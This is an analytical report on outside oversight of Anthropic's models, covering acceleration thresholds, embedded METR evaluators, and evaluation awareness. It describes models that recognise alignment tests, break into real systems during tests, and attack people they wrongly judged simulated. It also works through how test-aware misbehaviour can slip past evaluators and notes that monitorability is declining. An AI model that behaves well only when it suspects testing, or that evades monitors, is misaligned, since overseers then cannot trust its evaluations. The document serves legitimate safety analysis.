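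Thresholds fixed in advance leave less room for interpretation, but Anthropic's experience shows that they still leave some. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 in a private version and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but they think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

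Measurements this rough can't separate 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores is 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that sets a threshold should also say in advance how it will treat a result whose interval includes the threshold. The cautious rule is to treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval lies below it. With an interval as wide as METR's, a threshold of 2 would count as crossed once the central estimate reached about 1.4. That would produce some false alarms, but it would also give the company a reason to measure more precisely.

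### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job is to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

A METR team started to receive this access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this on the 15th and said the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic thinks evaluators should be experts and own no shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees have desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is deeper than in a 2025 pilot review, when METR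 worked from documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic supplied.

Preparing transcripts for an outside group led Anthropic to a break-in that its own search had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had overlooked and found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

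*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, and took no payment. In its first major use of its power to redact, Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

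That is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing ways to build AI faster would make the race worse. But secrecy also means the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that people outside can't see. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A legislature or regulator could read the full report in confidence and check METR's judgement.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

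METR's findings are some evidence against the suspicion that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. It published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and it disputed the company's account of its own threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can report that Anthropic has broken a commitment but, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal power to make the company stop. Evaluators can supply evidence for the test of conduct, but someone else needs the power to act on it.

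### When models recognise a test

Passing a test counts for less if the model detected that it was being tested. AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently, so Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that the suspicion affected a choice. It found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how large the effect is, or even whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

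Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the tasks it classifies as real and in none that it flags as possible tests. If it flags 96 percent of evaluation tasks, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 percent of runs on average. The model then has a 45 percent chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving.

A similar doubt applies to newer models, which behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The forum commenter mkatavic raises the same problem about falling scores on misalignment tests, which could mean that a model is better aligned or that it hides misalignment better. He would be more convinced if each generation of models faced new tests that researchers had also run on older models. New tests would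 show whether developers had only trained away the faults that the old tests detect, although a capable model may recognise the new tests too.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model believes it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed AISI's July test and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence of misalignment. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a failure because the model thought the test was fake and then accept a pass from a model that thought the same.

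Monitoring models in real use avoids part of the problem, but it is also getting harder. AISI has tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent, such as whether its written reasoning reveals its plans. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This is an early warning for developers who want to pass each capability threshold only while people can still monitor models.

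### Could anyone ever confirm it?

A sceptic can object that these tests measure only substitutes for the real danger. Nobody can rehearse losing control of a superintelligent system, and a model might pass every test until it was powerful enough for its behaviour to matter. Even decades without a catastrophe might be luck. On this view, no evidence could confirm that a developer was building AI wisely, and a developer that passed the tests might feel safer without being safer.

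The objection is right that a responsible-timing argument is hard to confirm. The argument needs all four claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Being 80 percent confident in the whole argument requires being about 95 percent confident in each claim, assuming the ones before it are true. No available test justifies that much confidence about systems that don't exist yet.

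But one bad result can greatly weaken the argument. Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80 percent chance starts at about 41 percent for the whole argument. If auditors then studied a model for a year and got no better at finding its faults, that person might lower the second claim to 40 percent, which would reduce the whole argument to about 20 percent without any catastrophe having happened. A developer whose claims fail hard tests has lost its justification for carrying on, though passing them wouldn't show that it will succeed.

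People who want to stop building AI also make claims that could be proved wrong. Lifland doubts that one or two years of research is enough to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If auditors found nearly all the planted faults within a few months, and the same methods worked unchanged on the next two generations of models, he would have reason to lower his estimate of the time needed.
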